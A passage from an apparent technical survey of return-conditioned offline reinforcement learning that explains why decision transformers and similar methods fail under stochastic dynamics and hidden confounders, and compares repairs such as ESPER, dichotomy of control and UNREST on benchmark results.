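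The decision transformer was much steadier. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that it could ignore an unfamiliar target, since its attention layers can give the return tokens little weight. To test this, they merged each return with its state into a single token. The model's score then depended strongly on the target, and fell quickly once the target exceeded the returns in the data. The original model was therefore steady partly because it did not respond to the target.

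Giving good episodes more weight in training and adding random amounts to the returns of the top 5% of episodes made RvS more reliable. The network learned to take the same actions for these inflated returns as for the real ones, so an impossible target produced something like the best recorded behaviour. The average score rose to 76.5, and the score on the cheetah's training-history data rose to 40.4. Capping the target at the highest return in the data is simpler, but on one of the three walker datasets, unmodified RvS did best with a target of only 80% of that maximum.

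Some policies barely respond to targets *within* the data either. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tried targets across the full range of D4RL returns and found that the decision transformer's returns differed from them by a root-mean-square error of about 21 points. On the cheetah, several such models behaved almost the same way whatever the target. Their remedy changes the target slightly during training and penalizes the policy if a higher target leads to an action that a critic rates as worse. This reduced the error to 9 points and raised the scores, but it requires learning a value function, which return conditioning was meant to avoid.

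Other researchers leave the policy alone and choose the target more carefully. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, a single network that plays many Atari games, predicts how likely each return $R$ is from the current situation. It then draws its target from a distribution tilted towards high returns:

$$P(R \mid \text{expert}) \propto P(R)\, \exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

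The first factor keeps the target plausible, and a larger $\kappa$ makes it more ambitious. However, as Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) point out in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, the same $R_{\text{high}}$ applies to every game, even games where no recorded episode comes near it. They replace the exponential with a per-game count of how often episodes with a given return came from an expert. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) describes a notification management system whose model learns quantiles of the return-to-go. The system's operators can then ask for, say, the 90th percentile of the returns that are likely from the current state.

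*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drops the consistency assumption. In each state, the agent asks for the highest return-to-go recorded from that state in the data. In a deterministic environment, this never does worse than subtracting rewards from a fixed target, because the highest recorded return-to-go from the next state is at least as high as what remains of that target. It can do better if the agent reaches a state from which another episode earned more. In a stochastic environment, the highest recorded return may have depended on luck that the agent can't count on repeating.

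The method of Wachi and colleagues searches for good targets in the real environment while trying to stay safe, which means keeping the total cost of its actions, a quantity separate from reward, below a limit. They first train a decision transformer offline to follow a target return and a target cost. With enough data and under their version of the near-determinism assumption, the return and cost that the transformer achieves differ from the targets by a small bias plus a smooth random function that shrinks as the data grow. This justifies modelling the achieved return and cost with a Gaussian process, which estimates a smooth function from a few measurements and indicates how uncertain the estimate is.

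The search starts from a pair of targets known to be safe. It tries another pair only if a pessimistic estimate of that pair's cost is below the limit. After exploring the safe region, it looks for the highest-reward pair there. Wachi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every pair it tries keeps the expected cost within the limit, and that it eventually finds nearly the best safe targets. This doesn't guarantee nearly the best *policy*, because the offline training may not have produced one. The guarantee also depends on an accurate Gaussian process, and they acknowledge that a few unsafe trials may occur in practice.

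On nine simulated robot tasks, this was the only one of seven methods to stay within the cost limit every time. The same kind of transformer exceeded the limit on two tasks when given the usual targets, which are the highest return in the data and a cost equal to the limit. On one of those tasks, where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, its cost was 2.23 times the limit. Tuning the targets reduced that to 0.77 times the limit, while the normalized reward fell only from 0.47 to 0.41.

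### Results on mazes, cheetahs and pens

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also used D4RL to compare two return-conditioned methods, the decision transformer and RvS, with two dynamic programming methods that learn values. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating the values of actions that are missing from the data, and TD3+BC adds a behavior cloning loss to a standard actor-critic method. The team tried several settings of each method in the environment and reported the best, so return conditioning had the benefit of tuned target returns.

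Dynamic programming won on most of the datasets, most clearly in AntMaze. Yang and Zhang list scores for the same datasets, which give an idea of the gaps:

| Dataset | IQL | TD3+BC | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, smallest maze | 87.5 | 78.6 | 65.6 |
| AntMaze, medium maze | 71.2 | 10.6 | 4.3 |
| HalfCheetah, training history | 44.1 | 44.6 | 36.6 |

None of these tasks has stochastic dynamics, so luck cannot explain the losses. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute them to poor return coverage and the need for stitching. The AntMaze data come from a very erratic behaviour policy, and the learner has to combine parts of different trajectories to do well. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets differ in many ways. A simpler navigation experiment, in which only the reward function changed, provides cleaner evidence. Return conditioning did well when the reward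 rose steadily towards the goal, and failed when the reward function made high returns very rare.

Return conditioning did better on Pen, in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. The data consisted of only 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations. The decision transformer outperformed IQL, while TD3+BC was highly unstable. The data contained high returns but covered few states, which is a serious problem for methods that estimate values. With 5,000 expert trajectories, dynamic programming performed better.

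## Why does return conditioning fail in stochastic environments?

Return-conditioned policies fail in stochastic environments because they imitate the actions that preceded high returns, including those that succeeded only by luck. The near-determinism theorem bounds the resulting drop in performance in nearly deterministic environments, but with more randomness the policy can choose badly even with unlimited data and good return coverage.

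### A gamble that looks like good play

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a one-step game. The agent can take a safe action that always earns 1, or either of two gambles that lose on average. One of them, gamble B, has a 50% chance of earning 1 and a 50% chance of losing 6. The behaviour policy takes each action a third of the time.

| Action | Chance of earning exactly 1 | Average return | Probability with a target of 1 |
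|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Gamble B | 1/2 | −2.5 | 1/3 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For gamble B it is

$$\pi(B \mid R = 1) = \frac{\frac13 \cdot \frac12}{\frac13 \cdot 0 + \frac13 \cdot \frac12 + \frac13 \cdot 1} = \frac13$$

A policy with a target of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages $\frac13(-2.5) + \frac23(1) \approx -0.17$, although it could earn 1 every time. More data wouldn't help, because the formula assumes unlimited data. Half of all recorded episodes earned 1, so poor coverage isn't the cause either. The data contain as many losses from gamble B as wins, but the losses are labeled −6, so they don't affect the policy when the target is 1. Other targets are worse, because the safe action always earns 1.

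Always taking the most probable action would fix the return-conditioned policy here, but only because of how often the behaviour policy took each action. If the behaviour policy had taken gamble B three times as often as the safe action, gamble B would account for 60% of the episodes that earned 1, and the return-conditioned policy would always choose it.

### When no target return helps

Sometimes choosing a better target return fixes the problem. In a version of an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.99 and a gamble that yields 1 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise. If the data contain both choices equally often, a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always takes the gamble and averages 0.01, whereas one conditioned on 0.99 always takes the certain reward.

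Another of their examples has no good target. A good action earns 1 with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise 0, while a bad action earns 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise 0. The behaviour policy takes the good action only with probability $\epsilon$. With a target of 1,

$$\pi(\text{good} \mid R = 1) = \frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon(1-\epsilon) + (1-\epsilon)\epsilon} = \frac12$$

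The policy earns 1/2 on average and the best policy earns $1-\epsilon$, so the regret (the gap between them) is $1/2 - \epsilon$. The only other return in the data is 0, and a target of 0 makes the policy choose the good action even less often.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, each action has the same result 99% of the time, yet the return-conditioned policy earns 0.5 instead of 0.99. The bad action seldom succeeds, but the behaviour policy takes it 99 times as often as the good one, so both actions account for equally many successes in the data. Coverage is about 0.02, so the near-determinism theorem bounds the policy's shortfall from its target at 0.525, close to the actual shortfall of 0.5.

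The result depends heavily on the behaviour policy. If the data contained both actions equally often, the conditioned policy would take the good one 99% of the time and earn 0.98. Even in the original example, conditioning on success does much better than the behaviour policy, which earns about 0.02.

### Luck is selected along with the actions

In a recorded episode, the actions come from the behaviour policy and the transitions come from the environment. Keeping only the episodes with some outcome $z$, such as a particular return, changes the distribution of both. If $h_t$ is the history up to state $s_t$, then

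$$P_\beta(\tau \mid s_0, z) = \prod_t P_\beta(a_t \mid h_t, z)\; P_\beta(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, z)$$

The policy learns the first factor and can reproduce it, but it cannot control the second, because the environment still uses its ordinary transition probabilities. Gamble B always wins in the episodes that earned 1, but only half the time when the agent tries it.

Paster and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They call a goal $z$ *consistently achievable* if the policy conditioned on it always achieves it. Suppose that the policy has learned perfectly, that it sees the whole history, and that $z$ sometimes occurs in the data. Then $z$ is consistently achievable if and only if conditioning on it leaves the transition probabilities unchanged:

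$$P_\beta(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P_\beta(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, z)$$

An earlier draft allowed policies that see only the current state, until other researchers found a counterexample.

The "if" direction is easy to prove. The probability that the agent produces a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities and the true transition probabilities. If conditioning on $z$ leaves the transition probabilities unchanged, we can replace each one with its conditioned version, and the product becomes the probability of that trajectory among the recorded episodes that achieved $z$. The agent therefore always achieves $z$ too.

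For the "only if" direction, suppose the agent always achieves $z$. Conditioning the agent's own trajectories on $z$ then changes nothing. Conditioning the recorded trajectories on $z$ can still change the transition probabilities, although Paster and colleagues conclude that it cannot. For example, suppose a corridor is equally likely to lead to either of two storerooms, each with a chest. The behaviour policy opens the chest 50% of the time in the left storeroom and 10% of the time in the right one. Among the episodes in which it opened a chest, the left storeroom is five times as common as the right, so conditioning has changed the transition probabilities. But a policy conditioned on opening the chest still always achieves that goal, because it opens the chest in both rooms.

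The agent needs only a weaker requirement to hold, which is that conditioning can make a possible transition rarer but not impossible. Otherwise the agent will sometimes reach a state from which no recorded episode achieved the goal. Gamble B doesn't meet this requirement, because an episode that earned 1 cannot include a loss.

Returns usually depend on chance and therefore often fail the test. Paster and colleagues' own method, ESPER, conditions on average returns instead.

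### Optimism in control as inference

Researchers had already met this problem in *control as inference*, which treats choosing actions as inferring which actions the agent probably took, given that everything went well. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) adds a variable $\mathcal{O}_t$ to each step, which is 1 if the step is "optimal". The probability that $\mathcal{O}_t = 1$ is $\exp(r_t)$, with rewards shifted so that none are positive. Conditioning on every $\mathcal{O}_t$ being 1 then weights each trajectory by the exponential of its total reward, as in Kumar and colleagues' derivation.

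The resulting policy follows from action values computed backwards:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp V(s')\big]$$

The exponential here lets the best outcome dominate, even if terrible outcomes are just as likely, whereas an ordinary value calculation would add the average of $V(s')$. Gamble B gets a value of $\log(\frac12 e^{1} + \frac12 e^{-6}) \approx 0.31$ instead of its average of −2.5. If gamble B and the safe action were the only options and equally likely beforehand, the inferred policy would gamble almost exactly a third of the time, like the return-conditioned policy.

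Levine attributes the optimism to conditioning the transitions, as well as the actions, on success. The agent then chooses actions as if it could influence chance, with a penalty for departing from the true transition probabilities. In a deterministic environment, no transition depends on chance, and the inferred policy maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for varied actions.

Levine's remedy for stochastic environments is to hold the transition probabilities at their true values and let only the policy vary. The value calculation then uses the ordinary average again, so gamble B is again worth −2.5 and its probability falls to about 3%. A return-conditioned policy can't use this remedy directly, because its training loss only fits actions in episodes that the label has already selected and contains no transition probabilities to hold fixed.

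The optimism resembles risk-seeking control, which is designed to favour uncertain outcomes, although *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) notes that the two calculations are not the same. Return conditioning differs from both, because with a moderate target return it can favour a safe action that reliably achieves that target.

### Delusions from hidden causes

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a different failure, which can also affect plain behaviour cloning. It happens when a model imitates a demonstrator who knew a fact hidden from the model. The model then treats its own actions as evidence about that fact, an error the paper calls a delusion.

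In their simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings of many rounds to predict which box the expert will open and what will be inside, but the recordings don't show where the prize was beforehand. The model correctly gives each box a one-half probability of being opened, and once the expert has chosen, it correctly predicts a prize. If the model chooses a box itself, it picks one at random and still predicts a prize with certainty, but it will find the frog half the time.

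The expert's choice is evidence about the prize's location $\theta$, because the location caused the choice. The location did not cause the model's own choice, so that choice is not evidence about where the prize is. Causal inference uses the do-operator to distinguish these cases. $P(\theta \mid a)$ is the probability after seeing someone choose $a$, and $P(\theta \mid do(a))$ is the probability after an intervention sets the choice to $a$. If $a$ is the box the model opened, the probability that it holds the prize is 1 under $P(\theta \mid a)$ but still 1/2 under $P(\theta \mid do(a))$.

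When there is only one choice, the delusion only distorts a prediction. Over several steps, it also affects the actions. Ortega and colleagues simulate an imitator playing five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time.

Suppose the imitator starts with no idea which machine is best, plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the play as the expert's choice, its probability that machine 3 is best becomes

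$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac13$$

This is higher than the initial 1/5, even though the machine paid nothing. If the imitator updates only on the result and not on its own choice, the probability falls to $0.25/(0.25 + 4 \times 0.75) \approx 0.08$.

The deluded imitator is therefore likely to play machine 3 again, which strengthens the delusion. In two of three simulated runs it settled on a wrong machine, and in one of these it played that machine 19 times out of 20 and won only 5 times. In three other runs, the imitator treated its past actions as interventions and was mostly playing the best machine by the end. Three runs of each kind are few, but the calculation explains the pattern.

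Ortega and colleagues argue that language models have the same problem. Someone who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has probably seen the menu. When a model generates that sentence without having seen a menu and then continues from its own text, it treats the sentence as if it came from someone who had seen one.

The delusion disappears if the model can observe the hidden fact, or if the demonstrator's choices depended only on things the model can see. It shrinks if later observations reveal the fact. Another solution is to let the agent act during training while an expert who knows the fact indicates what they would have done at each step. The agent then learns to treat the results of its actions, but not the actions themselves, as evidence about the fact. Ortega and colleagues considered the problem open when only recordings are available. More recordings don't solve it, because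 the hidden fact influenced the demonstrator's choices in all of them.

### How the two failures combine

Luck misleads a return-conditioned policy when an action's outcome varies by chance, even if the agent can see everything the demonstrator saw. A delusion requires a hidden fact that influenced the demonstrator, but it can occur even if nothing else is random. Both problems occur when a hidden fact affects the demonstrator's actions and the return, and outcomes still vary by chance once that fact is fixed.

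Suppose a motorway journey takes 20 minutes on clear days and 60 on jammed days, and half of all days are clear. A back road always takes 35 minutes. Half the drivers in the data have heard a traffic report and take the motorway only when it is clear. The others choose a road at random. The data include each driver's road and journey time, but not the traffic reports.

| Motorway journeys | Share on clear days | Average time |
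|---|---|---|
| If the agent always takes the motorway | 50% | 40 minutes |
| All those in the data | 75% | 30 minutes |
| Those in the data that took 20 minutes | 100% | 20 minutes |

The informed drivers raise the share of clear days from 50% to 75%, and selecting the fast journeys raises it to 100%. A policy conditioned on a 20-minute journey always takes the motorway and averages 40 minutes, 5 minutes longer than the back road.

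Averaging over all recorded motorway journeys removes the effect of selecting fast ones, but a critic that does this still estimates 30 minutes and chooses the motorway. Averaging can correct for luck when the data include the bad outcomes, as they do for gamble B, but it doesn't correct for what the drivers knew.

Ortega and colleagues add that choosing a goal is itself an action. Conditioning on a 20-minute journey makes the model assign a higher probability to a clear road, but wanting a fast journey doesn't affect the traffic.

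### Why common benchmarks hid the problem

The benchmarks that made return conditioning popular are nearly deterministic. In the simulated locomotion tasks and most Atari games, an action sequence that earned a high return once will usually earn it again if repeated from the same starting point.

Paster and colleagues built three tests in which this is not true. The first is the gambling game. The second is Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly, except that 20% of the time it fails to place a piece in the rightmost column when it should. Half the data come from a player that nearly always makes the best move, and half from one that keeps stacking pieces on the right, which works only if the opponent fails to block. The third is a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random and the agent earns 1 for making a tile worth 128.

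The table gives the best average return of each method after tuning the target. The most that any policy can average is 1.

| Test | Decision transformer | Simple return-conditioned network | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The gambling result is close to the predicted −0.17, given the variation between runs. In 2048, training on all 5 million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve the return-conditioned policy. The Connect Four results are less clear. The decision transformer beats CQL in the table, but Paster and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that a return-conditioned agent could not average more than 0.2, which is close to the simple network's score.

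### Newer tests in noisy environments

Omori and colleagues (2025) list failure under high randomness as one of the decision transformer's two major known problems. *STORI* (2025) offers a benchmark and taxonomy for stochastic environments. Some earlier comparisons trained the policies on deterministic data and added noise only in testing. This misses much of the problem, which comes from luck affecting the return labels in the training data.

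*Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis, 2026) trains and tests three methods in a simulated mobile network with five users and three base stations. The agent adjusts how strong a signal must be for a user to connect to each station. Users walk around at random, which changes their signals. The training data contained 500 episodes from an expert policy and 500 from a mediocre one. When the users' movements were more varied, the mediocre policy sometimes beat the expert by chance.

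The scores below are on a scale where random play gets 0 and the expert gets 100. The critic-guided version also trains the transformer to favour actions for which a critic predicts a high return.

| Method | Limited movement | High movement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 95.1 | 81.5 | −13.6 |
| Critic-guided decision transformer | 95.6 | 83.0 | −12.6 |
| CQL | 94.6 | 84.8 | −9.8 |

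The 3-point gap is weak evidence that luck misled the decision transformer, although the scores are in the order we would expect if it had. Returns in the high-movement setting had standard deviations of about 50, and each score is an average over only 30 episodes.

Helson and colleagues suggest two reasons why the decision transformer remained competitive. Users walk in straight lines between random points, so a model that sees past signals can predict where they are going. The data may also have contained enough expert episodes to limit the influence of episodes that earned high returns by luck.

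In a pricing simulation from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, return conditioning also did better with good data. A shop has 20 periods to sell 30 perishable items to a random number of customers. When the data came from a nearly optimal pricing policy, the decision transformer earned 96.3% of the best possible average return and RvS earned 97.0%. Plain cloning earned 96.8%, so conditioning on returns made almost no difference. When 90% of the prices in the data were random, the two return-conditioned methods fell to 86%, while cloning stayed above 95% and CQL near 92%. The survey attributes the drop to a lack of examples near the target return. Lucky sales could also have contributed, but the simulation doesn't separate the two causes.

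Noise also does less harm when it affects all actions equally. If the actions' returns have different averages but the same bell-shaped spread, a high return is still better evidence for the action with the higher average. Return conditioning does so badly in the gambling game because the bad actions' returns vary much more than the good action's.

An opponent can be another source of luck. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) describes a game in which two safe actions each return 8. If the opponent replies well to a risky action and the agent then plays its best move, the action returns 5 with probability 0.9 or 15 with probability 0.1, for an expected return of 6. If the opponent replies badly, the agent can always get 15.

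The training data came from players who acted at random, so many of the high payoffs were due to the opponent's mistakes. Against an optimal opponent, a decision transformer with a high target earned less than a method that averaged over the random transitions. An earlier variant designed for hostile opponents also earned less than that method. It assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, but does not account for how unlikely the payoff of 15 is. The dataset contained 100,000 episodes and covered every possible course of the game, so missing data cannot explain the failure.

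## Can the labels be changed so that luck no longer counts?

Luck no longer affects a return label if the label averages over chance but not over the agent's actions. In the gambling game, every episode with gamble B would get the label −2.5, whether the agent won 1 or lost 6, and the safe episodes would keep their label of 1. A policy given a target return of 1 would then always take the safe action.

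In longer episodes, the label should average over luck but not over the agent's own later choices. The robot in the corridor earned 10 if it walked on and opened the chest, and 0 if it walked on and left. Averaging over everything that followed walking on gives 6, the action value $Q$. But the user should still be able to ask for 10, because opening the chest is the robot's choice. A better label is the average return of a kind of behaviour, such as walking on and then opening the chest.

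### Clustering episodes by behaviour

Paster and colleagues compute such labels with ESPER (environment-stochasticity-independent representations), which sorts the recorded episodes into clusters. Each cluster should look like data from a single policy acting in the real environment. ESPER has three phases.

In the first phase, a clustering network reads an episode and assigns it a cluster $c$. Another network predicts each action from the state and the cluster. A transition predictor estimates the next state from the history $h_t$, the action and the cluster. Training alternates between two losses:

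$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, c) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, c)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{transition}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, c)\big]$$

The second loss trains the transition predictor to use the cluster to predict transitions as accurately as possible, while the last term of the first loss penalizes clusters that improve those predictions. If ESPER put winning and losing gambles in separate clusters, this term would penalize the split because the cluster would reveal the result. Putting all episodes in a single cluster would avoid the penalty. To prevent this, the first term rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions.

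In the second phase, a network $f$ learns to predict the return $R$ from the cluster $c$, with the loss $\mathbb{E}[(R - f(c))^2]$. The mean minimizes a squared error, so $f$ learns the average return, which is −2.5 for gamble B. At each step, ESPER makes this prediction for the rest of the episode and uses it as the step's label $\bar R_t$. The third phase is ordinary return conditioning with the new label, using the loss $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \bar R_t)]$.

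On the three stochastic tests from the previous section, ESPER had the best score or shared it:

| Test | ESPER | Decision transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

CQL also solves the gambling game, because a learned value already averages over outcomes. The other two tests are therefore better evidence of whether relabelling is worth the extra work. ESPER clearly beats CQL in Connect Four, but its lead in 2048 is only slightly larger than the standard deviations across three runs. ESPER also followed its targets better. In 2048, changing the target moved its win rate between 30% and 80%.

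Another experiment supports this explanation. Paster and colleagues trained several agents on the gambling game with different settings, and the agents did worse when their clusters improved the transition predictor's predictions.

A deterministic environment has no luck to remove, so the best clustering gives every episode its own cluster, and ESPER reduces to ordinary return conditioning. On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, ESPER averaged 64.2, compared with 62.7 for the decision transformer in the same experiments.

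### Dichotomy of control

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, point out two gaps in ESPER. Its transition predictor forecasts the next state but not the reward, so the clusters can still depend on luck that affects only the reward. Two very different behaviours can also have the same average return. Suppose half the drivers in the data steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, with equal results. A policy that receives only the average return and outputs the average steering angle will drive straight into the obstacle.

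Their method instead conditions the policy on a learned vector $z$ that describes the agent's future behaviour. An encoder $q(z \mid \tau)$ computes it from the recorded episode. The encoder and the policy minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t, z)\Big]$$

subject to two constraints at every step:

$$\text{MI}(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \text{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0$$

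Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. The constraints allow $z$ to contain information about whether the agent will take gamble B, but not about whether it will win. Some earlier methods only limited the *total* information about the future in $z$. Yang and colleagues argue that this forces a bad trade-off, because a tight limit removes information about the agent's actions and a loose one leaves in information about luck.

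In practice, the method replaces the constraints with a penalty. It trains another network to distinguish the real reward and next state from random ones drawn from the data, and penalizes the encoder if $z$ makes this easier.

A user can't ask for a high return directly, because the numbers in $z$ have no obvious meaning. The method therefore learns which vectors are likely from the starting state and trains a value function $V(z)$ to predict the return of each. It then draws many candidates and gives the policy the one with the highest predicted return.

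Yang and colleagues call a policy consistent if it really earns $V(z)$ on average when conditioned on $z$. They prove that this holds for every $z$ that occurs in the data, provided that:

- the constraints hold exactly;
- the recorded rewards and transitions have the same probabilities as in the environment, given the history and the action;
- the policy and the value function fit the data perfectly.

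Under these conditions, the policy generates each trajectory as often as it occurs among the recorded episodes with that $z$, so its average return matches theirs. The theorem guarantees an accurate forecast of average return, but not that any available $z$ produces the best policy.

A policy without memory can still get the average return right, even if it generates trajectories other than those its label covers. Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice and earns the sum of its choices, and one $z$ covers the episodes (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally. A policy that can't remember its first choice will also produce (0, 1) and (1, 0), but it still averages 1. Yang and colleagues prove that consistency holds for policies without memory in any Markov environment, if the constraints also hold when the history is left out.

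Their first experiment uses the example from the previous section in which no target return helps, with $p$ as the probability that the good action fails. They trained on 1,000 samples for values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5. Return conditioning and filtered cloning chose between the actions at random and averaged a return of 0.5, while dichotomy of control came close to the maximum of $1-p$, which is 0.9 at $p = 0.1$.

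Luck explains only part of the difference here. A target of 1 is what the user wants, and conditioning on it improves on the behaviour policy. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* argues that conditioning on the right kind of success fails mainly by being too conservative. Dichotomy of control avoids this problem because it compares the average returns of different behaviours and picks the best.

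In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a slippery grid and sometimes slides sideways. Each dataset contained 100 episodes from a trained agent that took random actions some of the time. With 30% random actions, the decision transformer did about as well as dichotomy of control. With 50%, dichotomy of control was better at every level of slipperiness, and with 70% the decision transformer had little advantage over plain cloning.

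### Shorter returns for driving

Both methods have to learn which transitions were due to chance, and this is hard in traffic. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) introduces UNREST, which avoids modelling the traffic and cuts the return short where chance starts to matter.

UNREST first trains two transformers to predict the distribution of the return. One uses the history up to the latest action, and the other also uses the state that followed. The difference between their predictions measures how much the environment's last move mattered:

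$$u_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(R_t \mid h_t)\;\|\;p(R_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)$$

For example, $u_t$ rises as the car approaches a traffic light that might change, and falls once the car has decided to stop. Steps where $u_t$ exceeds a threshold count as uncertain. In uncertain stretches, a dummy token replaces the label and the policy imitates the data. Elsewhere, the label is the reward collected before the next uncertain stretch and the number of steps until then.

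Li and colleagues prove the same bound as the near-determinism theorem, but with the stretch length $h$ in place of the episode length. Relative to the largest possible return, the bound is 10 times tighter for a stretch of 100 steps than for an episode of 1,000, if coverage and randomness stay the same.

They trained on 30 hours of driving by the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator. The driving score in the table combines efficiency, safety and comfort. They also compared the methods on D4RL locomotion, in its standard form and on three tasks with added randomness.

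| Method | Driving, familiar town | Driving, new town | Locomotion with noise | Standard locomotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 55.2 | 47.6 | 83.8 | 74.7 |
| ESPER | 54.8 | 51.2 | 88.8 | 64.2 |
| Dichotomy of control | 56.9 | 54.4 | 92.8 | 70.4 |
| UNREST | 63.5 | 62.9 | 96.0 | 73.0 |

All three repairs help on the noisy locomotion tasks, but none helps on the standard ones. The scores on the standard tasks come partly from different papers, though, and ESPER slightly beat the decision transformer when Paster and colleagues ran both. In the familiar town, ESPER and dichotomy of control are no better than the decision transformer, given the variation between runs. IQL, which learns values, scored 55.9 in the familiar town and 52.2 in the new one, so these two methods had no clear advantage over ordinary offline reinforcement learning either.

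Much of UNREST's gain may come from shorter returns. A variant that cut every episode into stretches of 100 steps, regardless of uncertainty, scored 59.2 in the familiar town and 58.5 in the new one. Even shorter stretches did worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to short-sightedness. Cutting the return means assuming that later consequences hardly matter. That is plausible when one junction has little effect on the next, but not when the effects of an early mistake appear only much later.

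Imitation in the uncertain stretches is safe only if the data come from a competent policy. If UNREST marked the choice in the gambling game as uncertain, it would copy the behaviour policy, gamble two-thirds of the time and average about −2.2, which is worse than the −0.17 from return conditioning. In CARLA the autopilot was worth imitating, since it scored 74.0 and 75.3, well above every policy trained on its data.

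### Opponents who stop making mistakes

An average return also depends on the opponent. In *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024) trained ESPER on Connect Four games from a mixture of weak and strong players. It averaged a return of 0.44 against an opponent that played the best move 30% of the time and otherwise moved at random, −0.42 against one that played the best move 70% of the time, and −0.98 against a perfect opponent.

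Their own labels assume that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the agent. This raised the score against the 70% opponent to 0.02, but the agent still lost every game against the perfect one. The practical version also ignores random transitions, which Tang and colleagues corrected in 2025. For an action $a$ and a reply $b$, their label is

$$Q(s,a) = \min_b\; \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\Big]$$

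The label averages over chance, takes the worst case over replies and assumes the agent will play well afterwards. In the game from the previous section, the safe actions therefore get a higher label than the risky one, so a high target leads the agent to choose a safe action. The evidence so far comes only from small artificial games.

Other recent labels use learned values to combine parts of different trajectories, which doesn't necessarily remove luck. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that replaces the future return with a value estimate only when the estimate is higher, so a high return that came from luck stays as the label.

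### What the repairs cost

ESPER needs five networks, two of them trained against each other, whereas plain return conditioning needs one network and one stable loss. Paster and colleagues say that this can make training sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that performance can vary with the clustering. They tuned the number of clusters and the weight $\beta_{\text{act}}$ separately for each environment. Each run takes only about an hour on one graphics processor. UNREST avoids adversarial training, but it needs two ensembles of return predictors, an uncertainty threshold and another model to estimate uncertainty during driving.

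ESPER and dichotomy of control still have one advantage over Q-learning, because they learn average returns from the returns in the data, not from their own changing estimates. Tang and colleagues' 2025 method lacks this advantage, because its label for each step includes the learned value of the next step. In their method, dynamic programming determines which actions are good, and the transformer only learns to imitate them.

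The repairs can also fail without obvious signs. If ESPER's transition predictor is poor, it can't detect that a cluster contains only lucky episodes, so training doesn't penalize the clustering network for it. Li and colleagues suggest that long, complex driving data caused this kind of training to fail in their experiments. Small clusters are another risk, because the average of three episodes still depends partly on luck. Dichotomy of control then adds to the error by choosing the candidate with the highest estimate, which the value function has often overestimated.

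None of these labels solves the problem of hidden facts, such as the traffic report that only some drivers had heard. Such facts violate the assumption that recorded transitions have the same probabilities as real ones.

The constraints can also rule out harmless labels. In the earlier example with two storerooms, ESPER and dichotomy of control would penalize the label "opened the chest", because it gives information about which room the robot entered.

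Even a perfect label describes only recorded behaviour. If one episode starts well and another ends well, averaging out the luck in each doesn't combine the good start with the good ending. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still falls short at this.

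## Can these methods combine good parts of different trajectories?

Stitching means combining parts of different recorded trajectories into a better one. Q-learning can do this, but return-conditioned policies generally can't, because each return label describes only the episode it came from.

### An example with three states

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show the problem in a deterministic example with three states, which we can picture as a corridor, a side entrance and a storeroom with a chest. An episode lasts two steps, and the only reward is 1 for opening the chest. The data come from two sources, which we can assume are equally large:

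- Some episodes start in the corridor. The robot walks to the storeroom half the time, but never opens the chest.
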